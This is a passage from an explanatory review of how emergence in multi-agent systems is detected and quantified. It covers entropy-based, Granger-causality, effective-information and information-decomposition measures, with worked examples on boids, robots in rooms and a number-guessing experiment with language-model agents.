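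The different standards and test data also make it hard to say which older results newer detectors have beaten. Chen, Du and Wang beat DETect on average in all three of their simulations, though only narrowly on traffic. Lee and colleagues improved on the 2020 detector for weak patterns. The three detectors from 2025 were tested on other data, so their results do not show whether any detector can now beat the 2024 scores for birds, pedestrians and cars. Chen, Du and Wang knew of no benchmark based purely on real-world data, and Kor and colleagues found no public dataset designed for their problem.

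Good scores on flocks, lanes and jams are also weak evidence that a detector would catch a behaviour nobody has described. Chen, Du and Wang's networks train without labels, but the researchers tuned the alarm threshold on labelled examples of the behaviour they wanted to detect. Tests on familiar behaviours could leave out many others. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a University of Maryland thesis, describes a systematic search that found more than a hundred behaviours that trained agents can develop across 12 systems, most of them new even to the people who had built the systems. Researchers could tune a detector on some of these behaviours and test it on the rest.

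## How is the amount of emergence calculated from entropy, prediction or causation?

A detector can signal that drones have begun to flock, but a designer comparing two flocks needs to know how much emergence each one shows. Several researchers have proposed formulas that give a single number, but they disagree about what to measure. Some measure a gain in order or the production of new information, while others measure how well a macro variable predicts itself or how reliably macro states lead to one another.

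### The fall in entropy

Mnif and Müller-Schloer (2011), in *Quantitative Emergence*, treat emergence as a change from disorder to order. The simplest version of their measure is a subtraction:

Emergence = H_start − H_end

where H is the entropy of some attribute of the agents. For boids that go from random headings in four compass sectors to all flying north, this gives 2 − 0 = 2 bits.

*Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey of such measures, describes two problems with this subtraction. The starting state is arbitrary. If half the boids had started out heading north and half east, H_start would be 1 bit, and the same final flock would score only 1. The observer may also change the level of detail. Someone who begins with eight compass sectors and later switches to four will see the entropy of random headings fall from 3 bits to 2, although no boid has turned. The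 corrected formula deals with both problems:

Emergence = H_max − H − ΔH_view

H_max is the highest entropy the attribute could have, H is its entropy at the end, and ΔH_view is the part of the fall in entropy that comes from the observer's change in level of detail. In the compass-sector example, this gives 3 − 2 − 1 = 0.

Dividing the result by H_max puts every attribute on a scale from 0 to 1. Mnif and Müller-Schloer suggest plotting several attributes together as a "fingerprint" of the system, and they tried this on simulated chickens. A flock that flies north while spread evenly over the map would score 1 for heading and 0 for position.

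However, the corrected formula measures how orderly the group is at the end, not how much order it gained. Boids that all flew north from the first moment now score 2 bits, although no order has formed.

Neither version shows where the order came from, so boids that merely obey a script can score as high as Reynolds's flock.

### Entropy as new information

Gershenson and Fernández (2012), in *Complexity and Information*, also start from entropy but count it the other way round. They regard emergence as information that a process produces and that was not there before. Let I_in be the entropy of what goes into the process and I_out the entropy of what comes out, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. Then emergence E and self-organisation S are

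E = I_out / I_in and S = I_in − I_out

If the input is random, I_in is 1, so E = I_out and S = 1 − I_out, which makes emergence and self-organisation exact opposites. *Information Measures of Complexity, Emergence, Self-organization, Homeostasis, and Autopoiesis* (Fernández, Maldonado and Gershenson, 2013) keeps this definition. Under it, boids that settle on a common heading score 0 for emergence and 1 for self-organisation, the reverse of Mnif and Müller-Schloer's result.

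Gershenson and Fernández also define complexity as C = 4 × E × S, which reaches its maximum of 1 when E and S are both ½. They tested the measures on random Boolean networks of 100 nodes. Each node is on or off, and a random lookup table determines its next state from the states of an average of K other nodes. E was low in networks with few connections, where most nodes stopped changing, and high in networks with many, where the nodes varied almost at random. C peaked when K was between 2 and 3, which is where earlier work places the boundary between order and chaos in networks of limited size.

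The main weakness is that pure noise gets the highest score for emergence. Gershenson and Fernández accept this because a random process produces the most information, and they say that the most interesting systems are those with high complexity (C). But C depends only on entropy. A coin that lands heads 11% of the time has an entropy of about ½ bit, so its C is almost 1, even though no toss affects any other.

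The scores also change with scale. The string 10101010 has maximum entropy when read digit by digit, since 0 and 1 are equally common, but zero entropy when read in pairs, since every pair is 10. In a cellular automaton known as rule 1, most cells switch between 0 and 1 at every step, so its emergence was above 0.5 for single steps and zero for pairs. Gershenson and Fernández recommend reporting a profile across several scales instead of one number.

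### A macro variable that helps predict itself

*Measuring emergence via nonlinear Granger causality* (Anil Seth, 2008) proposes a measure that, unlike the entropy measures, compares the group with its members. Seth holds that an emergent process depends on its parts but is also partly autonomous from them, and he uses prediction to measure both the dependence and the autonomy.

Seth borrows a test from economics. A variable B "Granger-causes" A if B's past improves a forecast of A that already uses A's own past. The size of the improvement is

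G(B→A) = ln(error variance without B / error variance with B)

If adding B halves the variance of the forecasting errors, G is ln 2, or about 0.69. If adding B does not reduce the variance, G is ln 1, which is 0.

For a macro variable M and parts m₁, …, mₙ, Seth calculates two things. The first is M's autonomy, which is how much M's own past improves a forecast of M that already uses the past of the parts. The second is the average of G(mᵢ→M), or how much the parts help to predict M. Then

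G-emergence of M = autonomy of M × average G(mᵢ→M)

Because G-emergence is the product of M's autonomy and the parts' average contribution, it is zero if either is zero. A wall clock's future can be predicted very well from its own past, but a flock of birds outside does not help predict it, so the clock is not emergent from the flock. If M's autonomy were 0.69 and the parts' average contribution 0.41, G-emergence would be about 0.28.

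Seth tested the measure on a simulated flock, with the flock's centre of mass as the macro variable and the birds as the parts. G-emergence rose when he strengthened the cohesion rule. The centre's past also helped predict where individual birds would go, which Seth called apparent "downward causation". In *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010), he again used flocking to illustrate both effects, and found in a separate model of predators that evolutionary adaptation increased autonomy.

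A measure of flocking should rise with cohesion, as this one does. The claim of downward causation is less convincing. In Reynolds's final program, for example, no boid has access to the centre of the whole flock, but the centre could still help to predict a boid's path because it roughly indicates where the boid's neighbours are. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* notes more generally that Granger causality is not causation in the strict sense, and that the result depends on the forecasting method and the variables the analyst picks.

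G-emergence's dependence on the forecasting method is a serious problem here. The centre of mass is the average of the birds' positions, so their past positions are enough to calculate its past. A perfect forecast from complete data would gain nothing from adding the centre's past, so M's autonomy and G-emergence would both be zero. A positive score therefore requires a forecasting model that misses something already in the data. One could defend this as a practical version of weak emergence, since the macro variable gives a limited forecaster a shortcut, but a better forecaster could make the emergence disappear.

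### Effective information

Records of an undisturbed system cannot separate influence from mere prediction, so another family of measures uses interventions. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi introduced the theory of causal emergence in 2013, and Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, explains its central quantity, effective information (EI). The calculation applies to a system with n possible states whose next state depends only on its present one:

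1. Put the system into each of its n states equally often.
2. Record which state comes next.
3. Calculate the mutual information between the state imposed and the state that follows.

In symbols,

EI = H(next state) − average H(next state, given the imposed state)

A system that cycles through four states in a fixed order has an EI of 2 bits, because each state has one possible effect and one possible cause. If every state is equally likely to lead to any of the four, EI is 0. It is also 0 if every state leads to the same one, since the state the experimenter imposes then makes no difference.

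The next step is to merge some of the states and repeat the calculation. If the merged description has a higher EI than the original, the system shows causal emergence, and the difference in EI is the amount of emergence. *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* (2023) illustrates the two levels with colliding balls. The micro description tracks every ball, while the macro description includes only the number of balls in each box.

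Hoel works through an example with four states, which we can picture as four rooms that a robot could be in. Three rooms connect, and a robot in any of them is equally likely to be in each of the three at the next step, including the one it is in now. The fourth room is locked, so a robot placed there stays there.

At the micro level, the experimenter places the robot in each room a quarter of the time. It then turns out to be in each room a quarter of the time at the next step as well, so H(next state) is 2 bits. For each of the three connected rooms, the next location has log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of uncertainty, and for the locked room it has none. The average is (3 × 1.58 + 0)/4 ≈ 1.19 bits, which gives

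EI = 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits

The three connected rooms can also be treated as one "wing". The experimenter then places the robot in the wing half the time and in the locked room half the time. The robot always stays in whichever of the two it starts in, so H(next state) is 1 bit. Knowing where it started leaves no uncertainty, so EI is also 1 bit. The causal emergence is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits.

The macro description has fewer states, which lowers the maximum possible EI from 2 bits to 1, but it is completely reliable. Hoel writes this trade-off as

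EI = log₂ n × (determinism − degeneracy)

Determinism is high when each state has a predictable effect, and degeneracy is high when many states lead to the same effect. For the four rooms, determinism is 0.41 and degeneracy is 0, so EI is 2 × 0.41 ≈ 0.81. Merging states can also raise EI when there is no randomness. In a network of six logic gates that Hoel describes, every state has exactly one successor, but many states share a successor. Merging states in this network raises EI from 2.43 to 3 bits.

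Hoel compares merging to the codes engineers use to send messages through a noisy line. Suppose someone wants to send twelve binary digits by placing the robot in a room and letting a partner see where it goes next. Using all four rooms, the sender can try to send two digits per step and finish in six steps, but many digits will arrive wrong. If the sender uses only the wing and the locked room, the message takes twelve steps and arrives without errors.

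### Does the macro level win only because of the interventions?

The experimenter used different starting frequencies for the two levels. The robot started in the locked room a quarter of the time in the first calculation and half the time in the second. If we use the same starting frequencies for both levels, the difference between the two results vanishes.

| How often the robot starts in each place | Mutual information, four rooms | Mutual information, wing and locked room |
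|---|---|---|
| Each of the four rooms a quarter of the time | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Wing half the time (each of its rooms equally often), locked room half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Merging states can never increase the mutual information when both levels use the same interventions. All the causal emergence in the example comes from the rule that the experimenter must intervene equally on every state at each level. Hoel lists Frederick Eberhardt, Lin Lin Lee and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson among the critics of this rule.

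In his 2016 paper, Hoel acknowledged that the choice of model changes the interventions, or "warps" them, and argued that this lets a good macro model get more out of the system's causal structure. He also considered the objection that the emergence is not natural because an experimenter imposes the interventions. He replied that nature can also intervene on a system, with its own regular frequencies, and that some of these may match a macro description. That could be true of particular systems, but the frequencies would have to be measured to find out.

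Hoel later defended weighting interventions equally at each level by appealing to how scientists ordinarily study causes. To find out whether a light switch controls a bulb, people compare "up" with "down" and give each the same weight, regardless of how many arrangements of atoms correspond to each position. He likens equal interventions at a level to a randomised controlled trial at that level.

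This is a good reason to weight the wing and the locked room equally if the aim is to compare them. It doesn't show that the wing has any influence that its three rooms lack, because placing the robot in the locked room half the time gives the same 1 bit at the micro level.

Comolatti and Hoel replied differently in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022), by examining about a dozen measures of causation from several fields. They found that all of them could be higher at the macro level, under many different assumptions, and that effective information was the most conservative of these measures. They also found that the measures are often higher at the micro level, particularly in systems whose micro level has no uncertainty.

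Another criticism is that the original theory picks whichever grouping has the highest EI, even if that grouping misdescribes the system. Suppose a robot moves to another wing 10% of the time from room 1 and 30% of the time from room 2. A model that merges the two rooms and averages their rates gives 20%, which is wrong for both. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) reports that later versions of the theory guard against such errors by requiring the macro states to predict the micro states to a set accuracy, as well as to have a high EI.

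### The 2025 revision

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, accepts that a theory of causal emergence should not depend on the assumptions behind EI. The revised theory drops the term for the number of states, log₂ n, and keeps only the other factor:

CP = determinism − degeneracy

CP stands for "causal primitives", and it runs from 0 to 1. Hoel also no longer looks for a single best level. He merges states step by step, records how much CP rises at each step, and adds up the gains. For the robot, the steps are:

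| Description | States | EI | CP | Gain in CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate rooms | 4 | 0.81 bits | 0.41 | |
| Two of the connected rooms merged | 3 | 0.92 bits | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| All three connected rooms merged | 2 | 1 bit | 1 | 0.42 |

The total gain is 0.59. Hoel calls a system "top-heavy" if most of the gain comes near the end, as it does here. He calls the entropy of the gains "emergent complexity", which is highest when every step contributes equally. The robot's two steps contribute 29% and 71% of the gain, so its emergent complexity is 0.87 bits out of a possible 1.

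The revision detects emergence that the old version missed. In one of Hoel's examples, eight states form two blocks of four, and the system is equally likely to move to any state in its current block but never leaves that block. Merging each block into one state leaves EI at 1 bit, so the old measure shows no emergence, but CP rises from 0.33 to 1. As Hoel made each state more likely to lead to itself, the gain in CP shrank, and it reached zero once every state always led to itself.

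Hoel still recommends intervening equally on all states at each level, but he says that emergence no longer depends on that choice. The robot example supports this. If the robot starts in each of the four rooms a quarter of the time under both descriptions, CP still rises from 0.41 for the separate rooms to 0.81 after merging.

But the table of starting frequencies shows that both descriptions carry the same 0.81 bits in that case. Merging four states into two raises CP because it lowers the maximum they can carry from 2 bits to 1, so 0.81 bits is a larger share of it. Since the revision, the disagreement has mostly been about whether to divide by log₂ n rather than which interventions to choose. A critic could accept every number and still say that the wing describes the robot's movements more efficiently without being a stronger cause of them.

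Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, extended the revised theory from a single sequence of mergers to every possible way of grouping the states. They credit each grouping only with the amount by which its CP exceeds the highest CP of any finer grouping beneath it. In a system with five states (one that the system only leaves, two that form a cycle and two that it never leaves), 5 of the 52 possible groupings made a contribution. The largest came from the grouping with one group for each of these three roles, which is the one a person would probably choose.

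Grouping states can raise or lower CP. In a system with six states, CP was 0.63 without grouping, 0.13 with a generic grouping, and 0.84 with a well-chosen one.

Hoel's first paper on the revision discarded groupings that misrepresented the micro level. It identified them by comparing the movements predicted at the micro and macro levels over five steps from every starting state. Jansma and Hoel left out this check because they found it made no significant difference, but they do not show the data.

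Size is the larger obstacle for multi-agent systems. Jansma and Hoel assume that the analyst already knows the probability of every transition, and their largest systems have 40 states. Eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways, and the number of groupings grows extremely fast as states are added. Ten boids with four possible headings each have 1,048,576 joint states, even if we ignore their positions. Recording only how many boids fly in each direction would cut this to 286, but the modeller would already have chosen the macro variable before the search began.

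## How does information decomposition test whether a group is more than its parts?

Hoel's theory can apply to a single agent, such as his robot in four rooms. Other researchers start with the members of a group. They calculate what each agent's state reveals about the future, then what all the states reveal together, and look for information that only the combination provides.

*Greater than the parts* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with human sight. A person who closes either eye still sees colour, so each eye carries that information by itself. The extra sense of depth comes only from using both eyes.

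### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

The method behind this work is partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, introduced. It needs sources, such as the current actions of two agents, and a target, such as what the group does next. Two sources X₁ and X₂ together have some mutual information with the target Y, and the method splits it into four amounts:

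I(X₁,X₂;Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

Red is redundancy, the information that both sources carry individually. Un₁ and Un₂ are unique information, which one source carries and the other lacks. Syn is synergy, the information that the two sources carry only together.

Suppose the target is the result of a fair coin toss. If both agents saw the coin, they have 1 bit of redundant information. If only agent 1 saw it, that agent has 1 bit of unique information. Now suppose each agent sees a separate fair coin, and the target is whether the two coins match. Either coin alone gives no information about the target, but both together determine it, so the whole bit is synergy.

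An older measure, interaction information, summarised such cases in a single number that was sometimes negative, and nobody could explain what a negative value meant. Williams and Beer traced the problem to the measure's mixing of redundancy and synergy, which can cancel each other out.

### Why someone has to choose a redundancy rule

An analyst can estimate the total I(X₁,X₂;Y) from data, and also what each source provides alone:

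I(X₁;Y) = Red + Un₁

I(X₂;Y) = Red + Un₂

That gives three equations with four unknowns, so the analyst has to fix one unknown, usually the redundancy, by a separate rule. The equations then determine the other three.

For each possible value of the target, Williams and Beer's rule takes the amount of information from whichever source is less informative about that value, then averages these amounts. A simpler rule, minimum mutual information, takes the smaller of I(X₁;Y) and I(X₂;Y).

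The two rules can give different results. Suppose a leak is equally likely to be in any of three rooms. Robot 1 can inspect only room 1, and robot 2 only room 2. Each robot's report provides about 0.92 bits, and together the reports always locate the leak, which takes about 1.58 bits. Wherever the leak is, the less informative report rules out one room, which provides 0.58 bits.

| Redundancy rule | Red | Un₁ | Un₂ | Syn |
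|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Beer | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Minimum mutual information | 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |

The simpler rule doubles the synergy, although the robots and the leak are the same. It also assigns no unique information to either robot, even though each inspects a room the other cannot enter.

Both rules also go wrong when two agents toss one coin each and the target is the full record of both tosses. Each agent seems to contribute its own separate bit, but both rules give 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy because they compare amounts of information without checking whether the content is the same. Some researchers therefore add an "identity axiom", which says that if the target is the pair of sources, the redundancy must equal the mutual information between them. For separate coins, this is zero. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that with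 three sources, no rule can satisfy the identity axiom and Williams and Beer's axioms while keeping all the amounts non-negative.

### Two agents that keep their parity

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, applied the decomposition to systems that change over time. Their first example works for any number of agents from two up. In the two-agent version, each agent goes left or right at each step. Their parity is "same" if they go the same way and "different" if they do not. Their next joint action is random, except that the parity stays the same.

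| Joint action now | Joint action next (each has probability ½) |
|---|---|
| Left, left | Left, left or right, right |
| Right, right | Left, left or right, right |
| Left, right | Left, right or right, left |
| Right, left | Left, right or right, left |

Suppose all four joint actions are equally common at the start. An observer who sees only that agent 1 went left cannot rule anything out, because agent 2 may have gone either way. All four joint actions remain equally likely at the next step, which means 2 bits of uncertainty. The same is true for an observer who sees only agent 2. An observer who sees both agents can rule out two of the four joint actions, which leaves 1 bit. So

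I(X₁;next) = 0, I(X₂;next) = 0, and I(X₁,X₂;next) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit

The choice of redundancy rule makes no difference here. Redundancy cannot exceed the information that either agent provides alone, which is zero, so the whole bit is synergy. If the agents keep their parity only 90% of the time, the synergy falls to about 0.53 bits.

Even an observer who sees both agents cannot predict what agent 1 will do next. The parity predicts only the next parity. Rosas and colleagues call this causal decoupling, and compare such a property to a "statistical ghost" that persists without any single part influencing it.

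In the second example, the current parity determines agent 1's next action, while agent 2 acts at random. The paper calls this downward causation because a property of the pair predicts what one member does, and no single agent's action predicts it. Agent 1 could do this by looking at both actions and going left whenever they match, so the case is less mysterious than the name suggests.

### Three tests

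Rosas and colleagues define emergence for a macro variable V that depends only on the agents' states at one moment. V is emergent if it carries information about the system's future that no single agent carries. A stricter version requires that no group of k or fewer agents carries it.

Rosas and colleagues compare V with each agent separately, whereas Seth's G-emergence compares it with all the agents at once. V can therefore pass their test even if a complete record of all the agents would make it unnecessary. They prove that a system has at least one emergent variable exactly when its parts carry synergistic information about their joint future.

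Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe three tests based on this work:

1. Emergence capacity: take the current states of two agents as the sources and their joint next state as the target, and calculate the synergy. In a larger group, do this for every pair and take the median. No macro variable is needed.
2. Unique information: choose a macro variable and calculate what it reveals about the agents' joint future that no single agent reveals. This applies the definition directly, but it requires full statistics on how the agents behave together.
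3. Practical criterion: choose a macro variable, calculate how well it predicts itself, and subtract what each agent reveals about it. The score is

Ψ = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(Xᵢ now; V next)

For the two agents that keep their parity, let V be the parity. The emergence capacity and the unique information are both 1 bit. V's current value predicts its next value perfectly, and neither agent alone predicts it at all, so Ψ = 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 bit.

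The tests can give different results. Suppose three agents move at random, except that the number going left always stays even or always stays odd. Knowing what any two agents do now does not help predict what those two will do next, so the emergence capacity is zero for every pair. Ψ is still +1 bit if the analyst thinks to use the parity of all three. A full decomposition would find the synergy without the analyst having to guess which feature to use, but the number of separate information terms rises from 4 for two sources to 18 for three and 7,579 for five. Riedl and Rosas consider it intractable for six or more sources.

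Ψ takes much less computation, because it needs only two variables at a time. Rosas and colleagues tested it on a 15-by-15-cell grid in the Game of Life. They set two self-sustaining patterns facing each other, ran the game for 1,000 steps, and used V to record which types of pattern were present. Ψ was 0.58, so the types of pattern at the start predicted the types at the end better than the summed contributions of the individual cells did.

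### When all the agents carry the same information

A positive Ψ is enough to show emergence in this sense, but a negative Ψ settles nothing. Consider ten boids that all fly in the same direction and keep to it at the next step, where north, east, south and west are equally common across runs. The flock's heading predicts itself, which is worth 2 bits. But each boid's heading also provides those 2 bits, so

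Ψ = 2 − (10 × 2) = −18 bits

Rosas and colleagues simulated flocks of ten boids, with the flock's centre of mass as V. Ψ was positive when the boids avoided one another moderately. When they did not avoid one another at all, they circled a common centre, and Ψ was negative because the calculation subtracted the same information ten times, once for each boid.

Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, correct the score by adding the repeated information back. Their first correction adds (n − 1) × R, where R is the information that all n agents share. For the ten aligned boids, the corrected score is −18 + (9 × 2) = 0, which makes sense because the flock's heading adds no information to what each boid's heading already provides. Sas and colleagues repeated the 2020 simulations with the same settings and analysed recordings of six schools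 of ten ayu, a Japanese fish.

| Group | Average Ψ | After the first correction |
|---|---|---|
| Boids, no avoidance | −1.39 | 0.66 |
| Boids, moderate avoidance | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Boids, strong avoidance | 0.34 | Almost unchanged |
| Ayu | −0.01 | 0.98 |

The correction reverses the result for the circling boids and moves the fish from no detectable emergence to a clear positive score. When all further corrections are included, the circling boids score higher than the moderate flock, the opposite of the 2020 ranking.

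However, the corrected score depends on a redundancy rule, unlike the original Ψ. Sas and colleagues used minimum mutual information, which sets redundancy as high as possible. If ten fish carry equal amounts of different information, this rule treats it all as shared and adds too much back. The corrected scores may therefore be too high, and a second rule would have been a useful check.

### Ten language models guess a number

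Christoph Riedl applied these tests to language-model agents in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*. Ten agents each name a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents do not see one another's guesses or know the size of the group. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

Agents that all reason alike usually fail. If ten agents have a target of 253 and all guess 25, the total is 250, which is too low. If they all then guess 26, the total is 260, which is too high, and the group can alternate between these totals forever. To hit the target, the agents need to make different guesses, such as seven guessing 25 and three guessing 26. Groups of people solve this game by settling into different roles.

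Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three prompts:

- **Plain:** the agent receives the rules and the advice to guess the midpoint of the remaining range.
- **Persona:** the agent also receives a character, such as a Serbian quantum-computing engineer in Berlin who likes classical music.
- **Persona and others:** the agent receives a character and an instruction to consider what the others might guess and to adjust its own guess to complement theirs.

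The macro variable was the group's error, meaning the total minus the target. Each agent's state was the difference between its guess and an equal share of the target, sorted into low or high.

Riedl shuffled the data in two ways to find out what scores to expect without coordination. The first shuffle swapped guesses among the agents within each round, which kept the group's total but destroyed any lasting role, such as always guessing low. The second rearranged the rounds in time to break the link between what agents did in one round and what others did later.

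Riedl also calculated total stability, which is the information that three agents' guesses together provide about the group's next error, divided by the entropy of that error. A high value means that the guesses together predict the group's next error well.

| Result | Plain | Persona | Persona and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant emergence capacity | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Practical criterion above zero? | Yes (p < 0.001) | Yes (p < 0.001) | Yes (p = 0.02) |
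| Total stability above zero? | No (p = 0.98) | No (p = 0.86) | Yes (p < 0.001) |

Stability rose only when the agents were told to think about one another, yet these groups were the least likely to show significant emergence capacity. In these groups, adding a third agent to the most informative pair provided no extra information about the group's error. Riedl concludes that the instruction produced alignment between pairs of agents, and describes the resulting group state as robust but redundant. The agents differed from one another more consistently when they had personas, and most consistently when they also had the instruction. The particular personas a group received made no detectable difference.

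Success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts. Across all the groups, neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but their combination did (p = 0.014), and each increased the benefit of the other by about 27%. Riedl measured both over the first ten rounds only, because groups that struggle play for longer and have more time to develop coordination. About 23% of groups had finished before round ten, so he adjusted for them statistically. A test of whether the instruction improved success by raising synergy fell just short of significance (p = 0.053).

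I would put more weight on the stability result than on the evidence of synergy. Only about 3.5% of individual groups had a significant score on the practical criterion, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. Riedl's combined test over all groups was still significant, which can happen when many groups deviate slightly in the same direction, but it does not identify any particular group as emergent.

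The emergence capacity results also reversed when Riedl analysed the same games differently. When he sorted guesses into three categories instead of two and removed each agent's steady trend, the plain and persona groups passed and the groups that considered others failed (p = 0.991). When he instead removed what a simple midpoint-guessing program would have done, only the groups that considered others passed (p = 0.025). Riedl regards the second baseline as stricter, which is reasonable.

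It is also unclear how the time shuffle worked. The main text describes a shuffle that preserves each agent's own behaviour over time, but the appendix describes moving short blocks of rounds for all agents at once, which would also break up longer patterns within a single agent's guesses. If the shuffle worked as the appendix describes, a real group could beat the shuffled data without any coordination between its members.

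Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups for each model and prompt.

| Model | Success, plain | Success, persona | Success, persona and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 | 51% | 71% | 58% |

The three larger models showed signs of emergence on most of the tests, while the evidence for the smallest was weak. For three of the four models, groups did worse when they considered others than with personas alone. Qwen3 agents sometimes got stuck in their reasoning. After learning that 8 was too low and 9 too high, an agent would reread the instructions repeatedly because it did not realise that the other agents' guesses had changed too. Riedl had to add a line telling these agents to repeat their last guess if they noticed they were reconsidering it more than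 once. The study used only one game and five models from 2024 or 2025, so the results may not carry over to other tasks or current models.

### Must emergent behaviour carry synergy?

In October 2026 Riedl and Rosas went further and argued that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. They complain that AI researchers use "synergy" for interactions inside one network, for a team's advantage over a single agent, and for the benefits of pairing a person with an AI system. Without a shared criterion, nobody can compare these claims or properly dispute them. Under their proposal, two laboratories that agree on the parts, the target, the time interval and the redundancy rule can check each other's answer.

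But a perfectly aligned flock fails the criterion. Each boid's heading alone reveals everything about the flock's next heading, so the information is entirely redundant, with no synergy. A defender of the criterion could reply that the boids carry synergy while the flock is forming, or that real flocks are never perfectly aligned. The corrected scores for boids and fish give the second reply some support. Even so, it would be strange if a flock counted as emergent only because its members still differ.

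Synergy can also appear without any collective behaviour. Suppose two agents each choose left or right at random at the start of a run and repeat that choice at every step, without perceiving each other. Across many runs, whether their actions match at one step perfectly predicts whether they match at the next, but neither agent's action alone predicts this. Ψ is +1 bit, the same as for the two agents that keep their parity. An outside controller directing both agents could also produce the parity example.

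A different shuffle, pairing agent 1 from one run with agent 2 from another, would distinguish the two agents that never change from the pair that really keeps its parity. The unchanging agents would still score +1 bit, while the other pair's score would drop to zero. Riedl and Rosas recommend comparisons of this general kind, and warn that synergy in behaviour does not establish how the behaviour arises. This is good advice, but it means the test depends heavily on the comparison with shuffled data. Elsewhere in the same paper, they treat any positive synergy as sufficient. They even include cases where an AI system's hint brings out something a person already knew, because the knowledge did not show in the person's own answers.

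The result also depends on what counts as a part. The state of the two agents that keep their parity can be described equally well by agent 1's action and the parity. The parity is then one of the parts and predicts itself, so the same bit becomes unique information and the synergy is zero. Mediano and colleagues accept this because they hold that a theory about wholes and parts should give different answers for different parts. That defence is fair for robots or chatbots, which are separate units, but weaker inside a neural network, where, as Riedl and Rosas note, a part could be a neuron, a layer or something in between.

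Some definitions of emergence do not rely on parts and wholes. Comolatti and Hoel (2025), in *Consilience in Causation*, define causal emergence by stronger causes at the macro level, so the robot in four rooms qualifies even though it is a single agent. Rosas and colleagues prove that their kind of emergence requires at least two parts. Riedl and Rosas reply that other frameworks do not distinguish synergy from redundancy, and that any claim that a whole is irreducible to its parts depends on this distinction. This is a strong argument for using their criterion when someone claims that a team is more than the sum of its members, but it does not show that every other use of "emergent" is mistaken.

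## Do different measures give the same verdict on the same system?

The measures can contradict one another even when a system has only two agents. In one pair, both agents go left or right at random on the first step, and from then on both do the opposite of what agent 1 has just done, so after the first step they always act alike and switch direction every time. In the parity-keeping pair, the joint action is random except that whether the agents act alike or differently never changes. In a third pair, each agent chooses independently at random at every step.

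All three pairs start with four equally likely joint actions, or 2 bits of entropy. Once the identical pair is in step, it goes only left-left or right-right, each in half of the runs, which leaves 1 bit. The parity pair still uses all four joint actions equally often, so it stays at 2 bits. The simple fall in entropy is therefore 1 bit for the identical pair and 0 for the parity pair. Gershenson and Fernández's measure divides the later entropy by the earlier one, which gives 0.5 and 1.

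In the identical pair, either agent's action reveals the next joint action completely. The other agent has nothing to add, so the synergy is 0, against 1 bit for the parity pair. For the macro self-prediction score Ψ, the obvious macro variable V is the shared action. It predicts its own next value perfectly, but so does each agent:

Ψ = 1 − (1 + 1) = −1 bit

For the parity pair, with parity as V, Ψ is +1 bit.

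| Measure | Identical pair | Parity pair | Coin-tossers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in entropy | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Synergy | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |
| Ψ | −1 bit | +1 bit | 0 |
| Ψ with shared information added back | 0 | +1 bit | 0 |
| Gain in effective information from merging states | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gain in Hoel's revised measure (CP) from merging states | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

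Entropy falls sharply when agents become uniform. Uniformity also makes synergy zero in the identical pair, because agents that always match cannot hold different pieces of information. Normalised entropy and synergy both rank the parity pair higher, but this agreement is accidental, because neither entropy measure distinguishes the parity pair from the coin-tossers, which follow no rule.

Hoel's measures give the first two pairs the same scores. In each pair, the next joint action depends on a single binary fact about the present one. That fact is agent 1's action in the identical pair and the parity in the other. Merging the four states into two by that fact leaves effective information at 1 bit and raises CP from 0.5 to 1.

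This result depends on how the identical pair behaves when its members do not match, which happens only on the first step. Suppose instead that two agents ignore each other, alternate between left and right, and happen to start alike. Their record looks the same from the second step on, but every state now has its own successor, so CP is already 1 and merging gains nothing. Rosas and colleagues object that Hoel's approach may count transitions that a system never makes. Here those transitions distinguish copying from coincidence, so the objection is weaker if an experimenter can put the agents in mismatched states.

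### Comparisons on flocks

Few published studies compare measures on the same system, and most of those use flocks. Rosas and colleagues found that Ψ was highest in flocks with moderate avoidance, and they describe this as consistent with Seth's findings. But *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* reports that stronger cohesion raised G-emergence in Seth's flock. Cohesion and avoidance are separate settings, so the two results may be compatible, but they do not show that the two measures would rank the same flocks in the same order.

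Ψ is low without avoidance because it subtracts shared information repeatedly. It is also low with strong avoidance, because the centre of mass hardly predicts its own future.

Under minimum mutual information, the full correction by Sas and colleagues equals how well V predicts itself minus how well the best single agent predicts V. This correction puts the flock without avoidance, which is the tightest, first. That is not surprising, because a group's centre often predicts its own future better than any one member does.

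The uncorrected score for that flock averaged −1.39 over 20 runs, with a standard deviation of 1.65, so some runs probably scored above zero. The recorded fish passed the corrected test for emergence but failed the one for downward causation. Their downward causation score was −1.28 before the first correction and −1.10 after it.

### Walkers that ignore one another

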